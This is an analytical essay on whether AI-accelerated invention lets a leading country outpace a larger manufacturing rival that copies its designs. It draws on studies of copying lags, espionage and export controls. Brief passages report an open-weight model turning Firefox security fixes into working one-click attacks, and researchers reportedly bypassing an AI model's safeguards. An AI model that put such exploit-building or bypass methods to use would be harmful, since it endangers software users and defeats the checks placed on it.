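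All of these tasks had a result that people could measure soon after each attempt. When OpenAI tested whether a model could improve laboratory methods, it likewise chose a standard reaction for joining pieces of DNA, partly because the reaction has controlled ingredients and a clear measure of success. Robot gears can take months of use to crack, so they would be much harder to use for this kind of test.

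### Guiding unskilled hands

A new factory also needs people who can carry out the instructions. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience for the study *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly gave half of them access to the best AI models of the time, while the other half had only the internet. Participants in both groups worked alone for eight weeks on tasks such as growing human cells and assembling DNA.

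OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research group where one of the trial's senior authors works. Yet only 5.2% of the people with AI completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. With AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% without, and those with AI tended to succeed about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

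The trial was too small to be conclusive, because only nine people finished the main tasks. It had a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a smaller pilot with ten participants, was also inconclusive.

Details of the larger trial suggest that the novices needed to see the work done. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of those with AI never gave it a photograph. The models also often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, errors that a beginner had no way of noticing. Today's models are much better than those of mid-2025, so the trial's estimate of the benefit is probably out of date. It is less clear whether better models alone would help with the parts of the work that depend on a steady hand.

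Showing people what to do as they work may be more effective. *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026) describes a system that displays animated steps and labels the parts to pick up. People who had used the surgical instruments fewer than about four times assembled them faster with the system than with a paper manual. This benefit seemed to disappear somewhere between four and six uses.

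In some ways, factory work is easier to guide than the laboratory work in Hong's trial. An assembly line worker repeats a few steps hundreds of times and can ask a supervisor, while Hong's volunteers had to plan whole experiments without human help. AI guidance could therefore shorten the first days of training for a large workforce, but there is little evidence yet that it can replace the 12 to 18 months that TSMC's American engineers spent training in Taiwan.

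### Could AI direction raise output tenfold?

Davidson and Hadshar imagine much more thorough guidance, in which workers would wear phones or other sensors and an AI would watch everyone at once, advise each person and reorganise whole factories. The estimate of a tenfold rise in physical output comes from multiplying three gains.

| Source of the gain | Basis for the estimate | Factor |
|---|---|---|
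| Average workers become as good as the best | The best workers in a company produce 1.5–2 times the average | About 2 |
| Average companies become as well run as the best | Top companies are 1.7–3.7 times as productive as the average | About 3 |
| People move from office work to manual work | A guess | About 2 |

The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10 in what they call a rough research note. The low end of their evidence, with no extra workers, gives 1.5 × 1.7, or about 2.6. The high end gives 2 × 3.7 × 2, or nearly 15.

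The estimate probably counts some gains twice, since top companies are more productive partly because they have better workers. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that top companies may also have better machines, which advice can't supply. Without extra machines, each extra worker would add less than the one before. In the Chinese steel plants, the gain from Soviet training was still well under 100% after 40 years. But the Soviet experts left, while an AI could keep giving advice.

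Even a modest gain in output from AI could outweigh the difference in factories if only the leader had it. Suppose the manufacturer has twice the leader's capacity. If AI direction multiplied the leader's output by 2.6 and the manufacturer had nothing similar, the leader would produce 1.3 times as much as the manufacturer. With a tenfold gain, it would produce five times as much. If both countries had equally good AI, the manufacturer would still produce twice as much as the leader, whatever the size of the gain.

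The gains might not be equal in practice. A country like the United States, with many office workers for each factory worker, has more people to move into manual jobs. But it would need machines for them, and might have to buy many of these from the manufacturing country.

### What AI can't work out by thinking

An AI can propose a thousand recipes in the time a machine needs to test one. The cost of testing is a fairly small obstacle. At the prices in Lam Research's contest, tuning 300 plasma steps would cost about $32 million at the best engineer's rate, or $16 million if an algorithm finished tuning each one. Either is a small fraction of the price of one EUV machine.

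Time is harder to save, because an advanced wafer takes about three months to make and some faults appear only in the finished chip. If engineers need six rounds of changes and each depends on the results of the last, the work takes 18 months, even if an AI analyses every result within a minute. Engineers can shorten this by trying many variations in each round or measuring wafers partway through, and a good AI might need fewer rounds. But a gear that has to run for 1,000 hours before anyone trusts it still takes six weeks to test.

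Simulation can replace some of these experiments, but someone has to check the simulator against real ones. Lam Research calibrated its simulator with existing data, but Kanarik and colleagues expected engineers to need new data near each target, where settings affect each other in more complicated ways. A better AI can choose more informative tests, but determining how a particular furnace behaves still requires a measurement from that furnace or one very like it.

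Companies that already run factories have most of these measurements but rarely publish them. A chip factory with 1,000 machines, each reporting 250 signals once a second, would collect over 21 billion readings a day. *SemiFA* (2026), which presents an AI system for analysing faulty chips, attributes a gap in earlier research partly to the secrecy of factory data.

Even the owner of the data may not have it in order. In the mirror laboratory's archive, the best earlier sample had no recipe or log, and one file was attached to the wrong sample. A separate AI had to sort through the archive before the agent could begin. A thief would have to do the same sorting without being able to ask anyone in the laboratory.

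### Whose AI and whose data

AI that supplies process knowledge helps most where that knowledge is missing. Suppose the manufacturer has twice the leader's capacity for some chip, but works from a stolen process and gets a 40% yield, while the leader gets 80%. They then make the same number of working chips. If AI raises both yields to 90%, the manufacturer makes twice as many as the leader. When both sides have the same AI, the leader's experience no longer gives it an advantage, and output depends on the number of factories.

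AI would help the leader catch up in products that the manufacturer already makes better, such as battery cells. It would have the same effect on yield, but the leader would also need to build the factories. AI could make those factories easier to staff. TSMC needed more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers in Arizona, and a similar project could need fewer if AI supplied knowledge of the process.

The leader therefore gains most if only its own and its allies' factories can use its best AI. That may be hard to arrange, since the mirrors in Zhejiang were made from recipes written by an American company's models. The manufacturer might also have its own models that are nearly as good. An AI that is slightly worse at choosing experiments can make up for it by running more of them, and the manufacturer has more machines to run them on.

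The manufacturer's factories also produce more data about most ordinary products, but the leader and its allies have better records for advanced chips, lithography machines and some precision parts. A company like TSMC or Zeiss might let an AI developer learn from those records, but it would give away much of what customers pay it for. Manufacturers in China have the same reason to keep their records from an American developer, and their government might forbid them to share.

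Using AI to write down process knowledge also makes that knowledge easier to steal. CXMT needed Samsung's former engineers to make sense of a recipe. A Skill Bank that explained each setting and the failures that led to it would need far less interpretation, and a thief could take it out of the country as a file. A leader that used AI to pass process knowledge to its own new factories would have to protect that knowledge at least as carefully as its designs.

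## Whether copying can keep pace with a fast-moving leader

A copy that takes three years to make may be nearly as good as the leader's current product or far behind it, depending on how much the leader has improved the product since the copying began. The Soviet Tu-4 bomber, for example, was copied quickly but was nearly obsolete when it entered service. If AI makes the leader's designs improve much faster, the manufacturer will have to copy faster too, or its products will fall further behind. Economists measured how long copying took before modern AI, and their results are a starting point for judging whether the manufacturer could keep up.

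### How fast companies copied each other before AI

In the mid-1980s the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American companies how quickly information about their work reached competitors. Competitors generally learned of a decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

Making the product took much longer. Mansfield and his colleagues also collected data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. On average, an imitator needed about 70% of the time and 65% of the money that the inventor had spent, Mansfield reported in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. A product that took five years to develop would therefore take about three and a half to copy. These figures cover only legal imitation, and for 14 of the products they are the inventor's estimates, because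 nobody had copied them yet.

Imitation time and cost varied widely around the averages. For about half of the products, the imitator needed either less than 40% of the inventor's time or more time than the inventor. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as invention. In these cases, the inventor often had know-how from making related products, which patents don't reveal. Patents were a weak barrier. They raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%, and competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

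So copying was far from free, which weakens the argument that a design takes a great deal of research to find but almost none to copy. But Mansfield's costs included building plants and buying equipment, and a manufacturer with suitable factories would save much of that. He also measured imitation time from when the imitator began its research, which could be well before or well after the inventor's first sale, so his figures don't show how far imitators lagged behind inventors.

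*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how long companies take to build on each other's ideas. The most common delay was 4.8 years for technology and 3.3 years for science. These delays are longer than Mansfield's one year, probably because a company can know about an idea for years before building on it.

### What East German spies achieved

The best evidence on theft by a government comes from the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. Its foreign intelligence service kept an electronic record of each piece of technical information its informants sent from the West, with keywords describing the contents. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used these records to estimate what the spying was worth. They matched 151,627 items to 16 industries, and two-thirds concerned computers and electronics.

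Glitz and Meyersson then looked at productivity, meaning how much an industry produced from a given amount of labour and machinery. The gap between East and West Germany narrowed most in the industries where the Stasi had recently stolen the most relative to their output, as would be expected if spying worked. An increase of one standard deviation in stolen information reduced the gap by 7.3 percentage points, according to ITIF (2022). Without any spying, East German productivity at the end of the Cold War would have been 13.3% lower relative to West Germany's. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the total return at roughly €10 billion a year.

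The Stasi might have spied most on industries that were about to improve anyway. Glitz and Meyersson tested for this in two ways in their 2017 working paper. In one test, they counted only information from informants who were already active at the start of the period. In the other, they used cases where informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both tests gave somewhat larger effects than the main method. Stolen information also had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other rich countries, as one would expect if only East Germany had it.

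The size of the benefit is less certain. The working paper estimated that West German industry was 189% more productive than East German industry in 1989, and that the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without spying. East Germany's relative productivity would then have been about 2% lower, compared with 13.3% lower in the published version. The working paper estimated a larger effect in electronics, where the gap would have been 562% without spying instead of 416%.

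Even on the higher estimate, East Germany was still far behind West Germany after two decades of theft. It had other handicaps, including a planned economy and a Western trade embargo, so its experience is weak evidence of how far a modern manufacturer could get. Spying helped most in industries that were already close to the West German level, and most of the gains came from relatively few high-quality items. Both findings suggest that China, which is close to the leader in many industries, could make better use of stolen designs than East Germany did.

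The Stasi's customers included Carl Zeiss Jena, a company with a Stasi office on its premises. In November 1986 the company requested documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered information in May 1988 on how to make such chips, then a sample in June and more of the technology in September. The company therefore waited at least a year and a half for the material before it could put the chip into production. A historian quoted by OODA Loop says that East German espionage reached its limit with the attempt to make this chip, after earlier successes such as copying IBM's leading mainframe of the 1960s.

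Industries that received more stolen information also applied for fewer patents, which suggests that East Germany substituted theft for research. Meyersson told the same journalist that spying was "a way to keep up" but not a way to lead. A manufacturer that stopped doing its own research would always trail the leader by at least the time it takes to copy a design.

### What theft costs the leader

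Theft can also slow the leader down. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) examines 164 publicly known cases of espionage against American companies, with China as the beneficiary in 80% of them. Within five years, the victims' revenue and research spending had fallen by about 40%. Companies that caught the spy before any secrets got out had no such decline, so the theft itself probably did the damage. The effect might be smaller for the many thefts that nobody discovers or discloses, since the declines were largest among victims that claimed large losses.

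China didn't clearly gain what American companies lost. Over ten years, American exports fell by 40% in the industries that spies had targeted, but Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China's share of the world market rose as a result. World exports in those industries fell by 10%. Kao and Tadepalli consider these results less reliable than their results for companies, because Chinese exports also rose in industries where the spying had failed.

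When a leader does less research, a manufacturer that relies on copying has fewer designs to copy. Theft also gives the leader a reason to guard its files better, but the victims hardly seemed to react. They hired Chinese science graduates, patented with foreign inventors and did business in China about as much as before.

### Stealing and guarding design files with AI

AI has made it cheaper to break into computers. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a test with GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The code that fixes a security flaw in the Firefox browser can become public before users receive the update, and an attacker can work out the flaw by reading the fix. GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim.

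A spy could use an attack like this to get into an engineer's computer and reach the drawings. The test doesn't show that anyone has stolen a design this way, and a well-run company would have further defences behind the browser. But a spy can use the same attack on everyone who hasn't updated their browser yet. The files for a robot are spread across the company that designed it and the suppliers that make its gears, motors and circuit boards. A small gear-maker is likely to be an easier target than the designer.

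Defenders can use AI to find flaws first and release fixes sooner, which would shorten the time such attacks work. They can also keep the most valuable files on computers with no internet connection. This works well for a design team in one building, but it is harder once factories need the files to cut metal, and harder still if the leader relies on factories in several allied countries.

Faster theft may not shorten the copying lag by much, if CXMT is typical. The company allegedly had notes on Samsung's recipe in the same year that Samsung developed it, so nearly all of its seven-year lag came after the theft, while it was hiring engineers, buying machines and getting them to work. Instant theft would help far more with a product like the Shahed, which a factory can start making soon after it has the files.

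### A simple model of copying a moving target

The following model is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose the leader's designs improve at a continuous rate *g*, and the manufacturer always builds what the leader was building *L* years ago, where *L* is the copying lag. The manufacturer's products are then exp(−*gL*) times as good as the leader's. If the manufacturer has *K* times the leader's capacity, the ratio of its output to the leader's, counting quality as well as quantity, is

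*K* × exp(−*gL*)

The manufacturer stays ahead as long as *L* is below the break-even lag, ln(*K*)/*g*. Suppose *L* is five years and the leader's robots improve at 7% a year. Each copied robot then does about 70% as much work as one of the leader's current robots, so a manufacturer with twice the capacity gets 1.4 times as much work done as the leader. If the leader's robots improve at 70% a year, each copy does only 3% as much, and the manufacturer's total falls to 6% of the leader's.

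| Improvement in the leader's designs | Break-even lag with twice the leader's capacity | Break-even lag with 1.6 times the leader's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 7% a year | 9.9 years | 6.7 years |
| 70% a year | 1 year | 8 months |
| 700% a year | 36 days | 25 days |

Because these rates compound continuously, quality doubles about once a year at 70% a year and every 36 days at 700%. For a copying country with twice the leader's capacity, the break-even lag is the time the leader's designs take to double in quality.

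A manufacturer with twice the leader's capacity and a one-year lag in copying, like Russia's with the Shahed, stays ahead unless designs improve faster than 69% a year. With a seven-year lag, like CXMT's, that threshold falls to 10% a year.

In the earlier formula for an industrial explosion, capacity grew and the manufacturer had to catch up only once. Here both capacities stay fixed and the manufacturer has to keep copying. If better robots also built factories faster, the leader's capacity would grow faster than the manufacturer's, which would shrink *K* and shorten the break-even lag.

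The model also assumes that quantity can make up for quality, so two robots that each do half the work of a better one can replace it. That is roughly true for carrying boxes, but not when a product has to meet a minimum standard, as a stealth fighter must to evade radar. By contrast, in the battles that Lanchester's formula describes, a force's strength is proportional to its quality but to the square of its numbers, so the break-even lag would be twice as long.

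Another simplification is that the manufacturer only copies. If its own AI can improve on a two-year-old design, its products will be better than exp(−*gL*) implies. Also, *g* should count only improvements that reach the factory. An AI might design a better robot hand every day, but the leader can't replace its moulds that often. Even a country with superb AI may not be able to reach a rate of 700% a year for products with expensive tooling.

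### The disagreement between Davidson and Kokotajlo

In August 2025, Tom Davidson and Daniel Kokotajlo argued about copying in the comments on Davidson's Forethought essay about outgrowing the world. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people.

Kokotajlo argued that leaking, spying and taking products apart happen at human speed. If AI lets one country innovate 100 times faster, engineers elsewhere will still need about as long as before to take apart a new product, understand it and start making their own. By then the product will be out of date. He had made a similar argument years earlier in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), which pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to make its first atomic bomb.

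Davidson asked why AI would speed up copying less than inventing. A copier can examine the product and whatever the inventor has published, so its task should be easier. If very capable AI does both jobs, both should get faster.

In the model, much depends on whether copying can keep pace with the leader. Suppose designs improve at 7% a year, the copying lag is two years, and the manufacturer has twice the leader's capacity. Now suppose the leader speeds up a hundredfold.

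| Case | Improvement in designs | Copying lag | Manufacturer's output relative to the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 7% a year | 2 years | 1.7 |
| Copying stays at human speed | 700% a year | 2 years | Almost zero |
| Copying becomes 10 times faster | 700% a year | 73 days | 0.5 |
| Copying becomes 100 times faster | 700% a year | 7 days | 1.7 |

If copying speeds up as much as inventing, the manufacturer is exactly where it started, because only the product of *g* and *L* matters.

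After a few replies, Kokotajlo realised that they had been imagining different rivals. He agreed that if Germany, France and Brazil all had AI as good as the leader's, copying might speed up almost a hundredfold. But he thought the more relevant case was one in which a single country had superintelligent AI and the others would need months or years to get it.

In Davidson's scenario, European factories would have access to Chinese AI that was about six months behind, and probably to American AI as well, since American companies would want to sell to them. Kokotajlo replied that Chinese AI would make copying faster than human engineers could, but not 100 times faster. Using *AI 2027* as a rough guide, he guessed that a six-month gap might mean a hundredfold difference in research speed. Even a rival that copied a product in a month or two would probably end up with something obsolete.

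With twice the leader's capacity and the 700% rate, that last claim is true of a two-month lag but not of a one-month lag. In the model, the manufacturer would produce 0.6 times as much as the leader with a two-month lag. With a one-month lag, it would produce 1.1 times as much, because it would have enough robots to make up for their outdated designs.

Davidson largely accepted the point about speed. He estimated that in a scenario like *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. He agreed that Germany might then copy too slowly, even with help from Chinese AI. But he expected the rapid progress in AI software to end and other countries to then catch up in AI. If the industrial explosion still had years to run, they would have time to copy the robots too.

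Kokotajlo agreed that trailing countries could catch up or nearly catch up if events happened in that order, but he expected the two explosions to overlap. By the time a rival's AI was good enough, the leader might have more than half of the world's useful machines and factories, and could refuse to trade. He also doubted that the leader would leave its rivals alone for that long. Davidson agreed that a country could outgrow the world if it got more than half of the physical capital that quickly, but he thought it less likely than Kokotajlo did.

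By the end, they disagreed mainly about how fast factories and robots can multiply. A leader with 15% of the world's manufacturing capacity, roughly the American share, would have to double it about every two and a half months to overtake everyone else combined within six months, even if nobody else grew. Davidson had estimated that the first doubling after AGI would take about a year. Overtaking just one manufacturer with twice the leader's capacity would require one doubling in those six months, which is still faster than Davidson's estimate.

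### Whether secrets would stop leaking

Kokotajlo also expected leaks to become rare, because when AI systems do the research in a data centre, few or no people know the secrets and a rival has almost nobody to bribe or hire. He thought the country with better AI would also be better at keeping hackers out. Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline a lot, but believed they had only ever accounted for a small part of how technology spreads, and that selling products and publishing results mattered more.

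When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it spent more computing power on each answer. According to Forethought's essay, even this graph made similar models much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one, R1, about four months later.

The CXMT case supports Kokotajlo, since the company couldn't have learned Samsung's process by hiring engineers if only an AI had known it. But a thief could still have copied the AI's files. Factory workers would also keep learning secrets until robots replaced them. Even with fewer leaks from the laboratory, a rival could buy a finished robot and take it apart.

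Kokotajlo has also corrected an error in his 2019 argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, an advantage large enough to take over the world), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 ideas a year, the leader is a year ahead. If everyone starts to discover ideas ten times faster, the same 100 secrets put it only about five weeks ahead.

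He compared the leader and its rival to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. If each side keeps all its ideas secret, the distance between the cars grows, but the second car remains three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from ideas that everyone can use, which he compared to a wind that pushes both cars, the gap in time shrinks.

In the model, a lead in ideas corresponds to *g* × *L*. If most progress is public, *L* falls as *g* rises, and the manufacturer can keep up. But if the leader keeps most of its progress secret, *L* stays roughly the same as *g* rises, and the manufacturer falls behind. To escape its copiers, a leader would therefore have to keep its ideas secret and still build enough products to benefit from them.

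Physical work also limits how much copying can speed up. Suppose a rival needs six months to obtain a product, ten months to work out how to make it, and eight months to build tooling and get a production line working. AI that made only the middle step ten times faster would cut the lag from 24 months to 15. If the rate at which designs improve rose from 7% to 70% a year at the same time, the output of a manufacturer with twice the leader's capacity would fall from 1.7 times the leader's to 0.8 times.

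### How far behind rival AI is in late 2026

Both men assumed a rival about six months behind, and measurements from late 2026 fall on either side of that. Many concern *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long such models took to match scores the best proprietary models had already reached. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months early in the year.

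Other estimates of the gap are longer. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train their models on public tests, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. Ahmed attributes this to export controls, China's immature AI chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers.

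These figures are relevant to how much AI could speed up the manufacturer's copying, but they don't measure the copying lag. A country whose AI is three months behind could still need seven years to make a memory chip. The figures also come from general tests, which may be a poor guide to whether a model can work out how to make a gearbox. And they cover only released models, so if the leader's laboratories keep better ones for their own use, the gap that matters for inventing new products is larger.

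At today's pace of progress, being three to nine months behind in AI probably doesn't matter much for copying. A model from early 2026 can read a circuit diagram or suggest furnace settings, and the rival's engineers would lose far more time waiting for tooling than using an older model. On this evidence, the present looks more like the situation Davidson describes, where both sides have strong AI, than the one Kokotajlo describes.

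The same gap would matter far more if AI progress accelerated as it does in *AI 2027*. If six months made a hundredfold difference to the speed of research, as Kokotajlo guessed, and the difference grew exponentially, three months would make a tenfold difference. A rival three months behind, like Kimi, would then copy ten times faster than people do, while the leader invented 100 times faster. In the model, a manufacturer with twice the leader's capacity would produce about half as much as the leader. A rival nine months behind would get almost no useful speed-up from its AI, and its factories would make products the leader had long since replaced.

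## Licences, remote services and export controls

A rival that can buy a design, or pay to use the AI that produced it, does not need to steal it. The leader's companies will often want to sell because the rival's factories are potential customers, but the leader's government may want to stop them. The manufacturing country's companies and government may be divided in the same way over selling its process knowledge. Information is hard to sell, however, and how much a buyer learns depends on how the seller deals with that difficulty.

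### Selling a design the buyer hasn't seen

Suppose a company in the leader's country offers a factory the design of a knee joint that costs $50 less to make. The factory's engineers want to study the drawings before they pay, but they could then make the joint without paying. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, called this a "fundamental paradox", because buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have it for free. Buyers who can't see a design first may judge it by what similar information was worth in the past, so an exceptional design might fetch only the price of an average one.

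Another problem is that a buyer can copy the information at almost no cost and resell it. The inventor could avoid this by keeping the information for its own use, but Arrow pointed out that others might be able to use it better. A leader with excellent designs and few factories would be in this position.

A patent lets the seller show the drawings and still demand payment. Arrow thought no legal protection could be complete, because using information reveals some of it and employees take what they know to their next job.

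Companies have found other ways to sell designs. They can demonstrate the joint without showing the drawings, though a buyer who obtains a specimen can take it apart. They can charge a royalty, say $20 for each joint the factory makes, so that the factory pays little if the design is bad. They can also include training in the licence. If the drawings are of little use without the seller's engineers, the factory has a reason to keep paying, so the tacit knowledge that makes a design harder to move can also make it easier to sell.

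In contract manufacture, the owner of a design pays another company to make the product instead of selling the design. Apple sends Foxconn the files for a phone, pays for assembly and sells the phones itself. The manufacturer sees the design and learns from making it, so this arrangement suits an owner who also has something the manufacturer lacks, such as the specialised assets in Teece's theory.

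An AI company could also sell ongoing help from its AI while keeping the model in its own data centre. A factory could try the service for a week and see whether its yield rose, which largely avoids Arrow's paradox. If the factory later stopped paying, it would keep every drawing and machine setting it had received but get no further improvements. If designs doubled in quality every year, its robots would be half as good as the latest ones after a year. The seller's main risk is distillation, in which the factory trains its own model on the AI's answers.

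### The German factory with an American AI

Davidson's example of American AI directing workers in a German factory depends on this kind of sale. Forethought expects several American AI companies to compete fiercely for such customers. Davidson expects most manufacturing to stay abroad, because robots would build the next generation in the country where they themselves were made.

That last step is weaker than the rest. Robots are easy to ship, so an American company could buy the first few thousand from Germany and have them build more in Texas. Production would stay in Germany only if its suppliers, power or existing machines made it a better place to build, or if the German government restricted exports.

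The American government could also forbid its companies to sell AI services abroad. Forethought objects that this would massively reduce their revenue and could send customers to Chinese AI companies. A ban would do a German factory little harm while Chinese models were only slightly worse. If faster AI progress widened that gap, a ban would hurt the factory far more, and the American government might be more tempted to impose one.

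Davidson also says that American companies could tell their AIs not to help foreign companies copy new technology. An AI could refuse to explain how a robot's control software works, for example. But it would still have to give drawings and machine settings to the factory, and it would be much less useful if it couldn't explain to a worker why a gearbox had failed.

Germany is also an ally of the United States, so the example doesn't show that designs would flow to a rival. Forethought notes that the United States and its allies produce more than half of the world's output, and suggests they could share AI among themselves while withholding it from authoritarian countries. A Chinese factory would then need its own AI or access through someone else, and such access may be hard to prevent. For example, the laboratory in Zhejiang that used Claude to write recipes for mirrors is a joint institute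 with an American university, and a German company might have a subsidiary in Shanghai.

### Who would tax, own and control the output

The country with the factory doesn't automatically get the profit. The robot sells for $20,000 and costs $14,000 to make, which leaves $6,000 for the German factory and the American AI company to divide. Forethought suggests that a single AI company might take most of the gain, while competition between several could leave most of it with the factory. The table assumes that the AI service costs almost nothing to run and that Germany taxes profits at 30% and the United States at 21%, roughly their current headline rates.

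| Per robot | One AI company | Several competing AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for the AI service | $5,000 | $500 |
| Factory's profit before tax | $1,000 | $5,500 |
| German tax on the factory | $300 | $1,650 |
| American tax on the AI company | $1,050 | $105 |

Competition between the leader's own companies would therefore cut its tax revenue by 90% in this example. Real tax bills would differ, because multinationals often book profits in low-tax countries, and Germany would also tax the workers' wages.

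Americans could own the factory too. Davidson asks whether American AI companies might use their profits to buy most of the world's factories and machines over time. Their shareholders would then collect the factory's profit after German tax, just as American investors collected profits from Chinese solar companies. But governments can block such purchases, and many already review foreign takeovers of important companies.

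In a crisis, location would matter more than ownership. The German government could requisition the robots or stop them leaving the country, whoever owned the shares. The American government could order the AI company to cut off its service, much as a robot maker that runs its robots' software remotely could shut it down. The factory would still have its machines, trained workers and the latest drawings it had received, so it could keep producing until those drawings were out of date.

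### When an AI's answer is an export

American export rules already cover "technology", which they define broadly as the information required to develop, produce or use something. A company that emails the drawings of a controlled machine to another country has exported them. Under the deemed-export rule, showing controlled drawings to a foreign engineer in California also counts as exporting them to the engineer's home country.

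The Commerce Department said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreign customer use software over the internet was not an export if the customer received no code or technical data. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department lacked that power.

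On June 12, 2026, the department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign nationals from other users at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone.

Two weeks later the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5. It ended the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 worldwide.

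The order arose from security concerns unrelated to factories. Researchers had reportedly bypassed the models' safeguards and could use them to find and exploit software flaws, and Semafor relayed a report that the White House was worried about Chinese access. But a German plant that relied on Fable 5 for its furnace settings would have lost access overnight, for more than two weeks.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's legal case weak because a user receives a model's answers but not its code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The department could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The essay responds that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June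 23, a week before the department withdrew the order.

A different legal theory may matter more for AI-generated designs. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a single AI answer could count as technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled product. An AI that sends a foreign factory drawings of a restricted missile part would then be exporting technical data, just as a human engineer would. An AI company could screen answers for such drawings, but it would have more trouble screening answers about heat-treating a gear, because the same gear might go into a tractor or a tank.

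The shutdown also hurt the United States. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes a backlash from industry and from governments that fear losing access again. Open-weight models became more attractive because nobody can cut off access to a downloaded copy, and some of the best are Chinese. After the June 2026 shutdown, a factory owner might accept a slightly worse model that runs on the factory's own computers.

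### Five weeks without chip-design software

In May 2025 the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens have more than 70% of that market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). Cadence got a letter about the restrictions from the Commerce Department on May 23, Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported, and Synopsys got one six days later. The department withdrew the restrictions on July 2, and Synopsys (2025) said it was working to restore its Chinese customers' access.

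The restriction was a bargaining move rather than a lasting attempt to stop Chinese chip design. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) explains that Washington imposed it because Beijing was slow to approve exports of rare earths. Each side was withholding something the other would have struggled to replace quickly. The restriction lasted five weeks, too short a time to show whether Chinese engineers could have managed without the software, because designing a chip takes much longer.

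Even so, the restrictions lasted long enough to hurt an American company. Synopsys's next reported revenue was below analysts' forecasts, and its shares fell nearly 18.5% in after-hours trading. According to Reuters, its chief executive said some deals hadn't materialised, largely because the restrictions had disrupted new chip projects in China. He also blamed problems at a large foundry customer, so the restrictions don't explain the whole fall. The affected business, which sells ready-made circuit designs, was growing again a year later, according to Synopsys (2026).

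Each interruption in sales gives Chinese chip designers a reason to buy from Chinese software companies, even if those companies' products are worse. If many switched, the United States would lose both the sales and the ability to use the restriction again, which may do more harm in the long run than the deals lost during the interruptions.

### China's controls on know-how and engineers

China has its own list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. It had already banned exports of rare-earth separation technology. In July 2025 the government added methods of making the cathode (positive electrode) material for lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries, a cheap and durable type that contains no nickel or cobalt. The other additions include methods of processing lithium and gallium, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2025).

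These rules cover know-how rather than batteries, so a Chinese company can still sell LFP cells to a European carmaker but needs permission to teach it how to make the cathode material. The commerce ministry said it added the controls because sensitive industries increasingly use these technologies, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). The introduction to CSET's translation of the list, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, treats the additions as a sign that China is confident of its lead in battery manufacturing.

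MERICS's *Chinese restrictions threaten Europe's hopes of absorbing battery tech* points out that China makes almost all LFP batteries. European governments had hoped that Chinese companies would bring their methods when they built factories in Europe, as foreign companies once did in China. Under the new rules, Beijing can decide case by case how much of that knowledge the companies may share.

In October 2025 Beijing went further and announced licence requirements for battery-making equipment and for more rare-earth know-how, according to Thomson Reuters' *China expands export controls on rare earths, battery materials, and related technologies*. Within weeks it suspended them for a year as part of a trade truce with the United States. Like the American software restriction, they were more useful in negotiations than as a permanent barrier.

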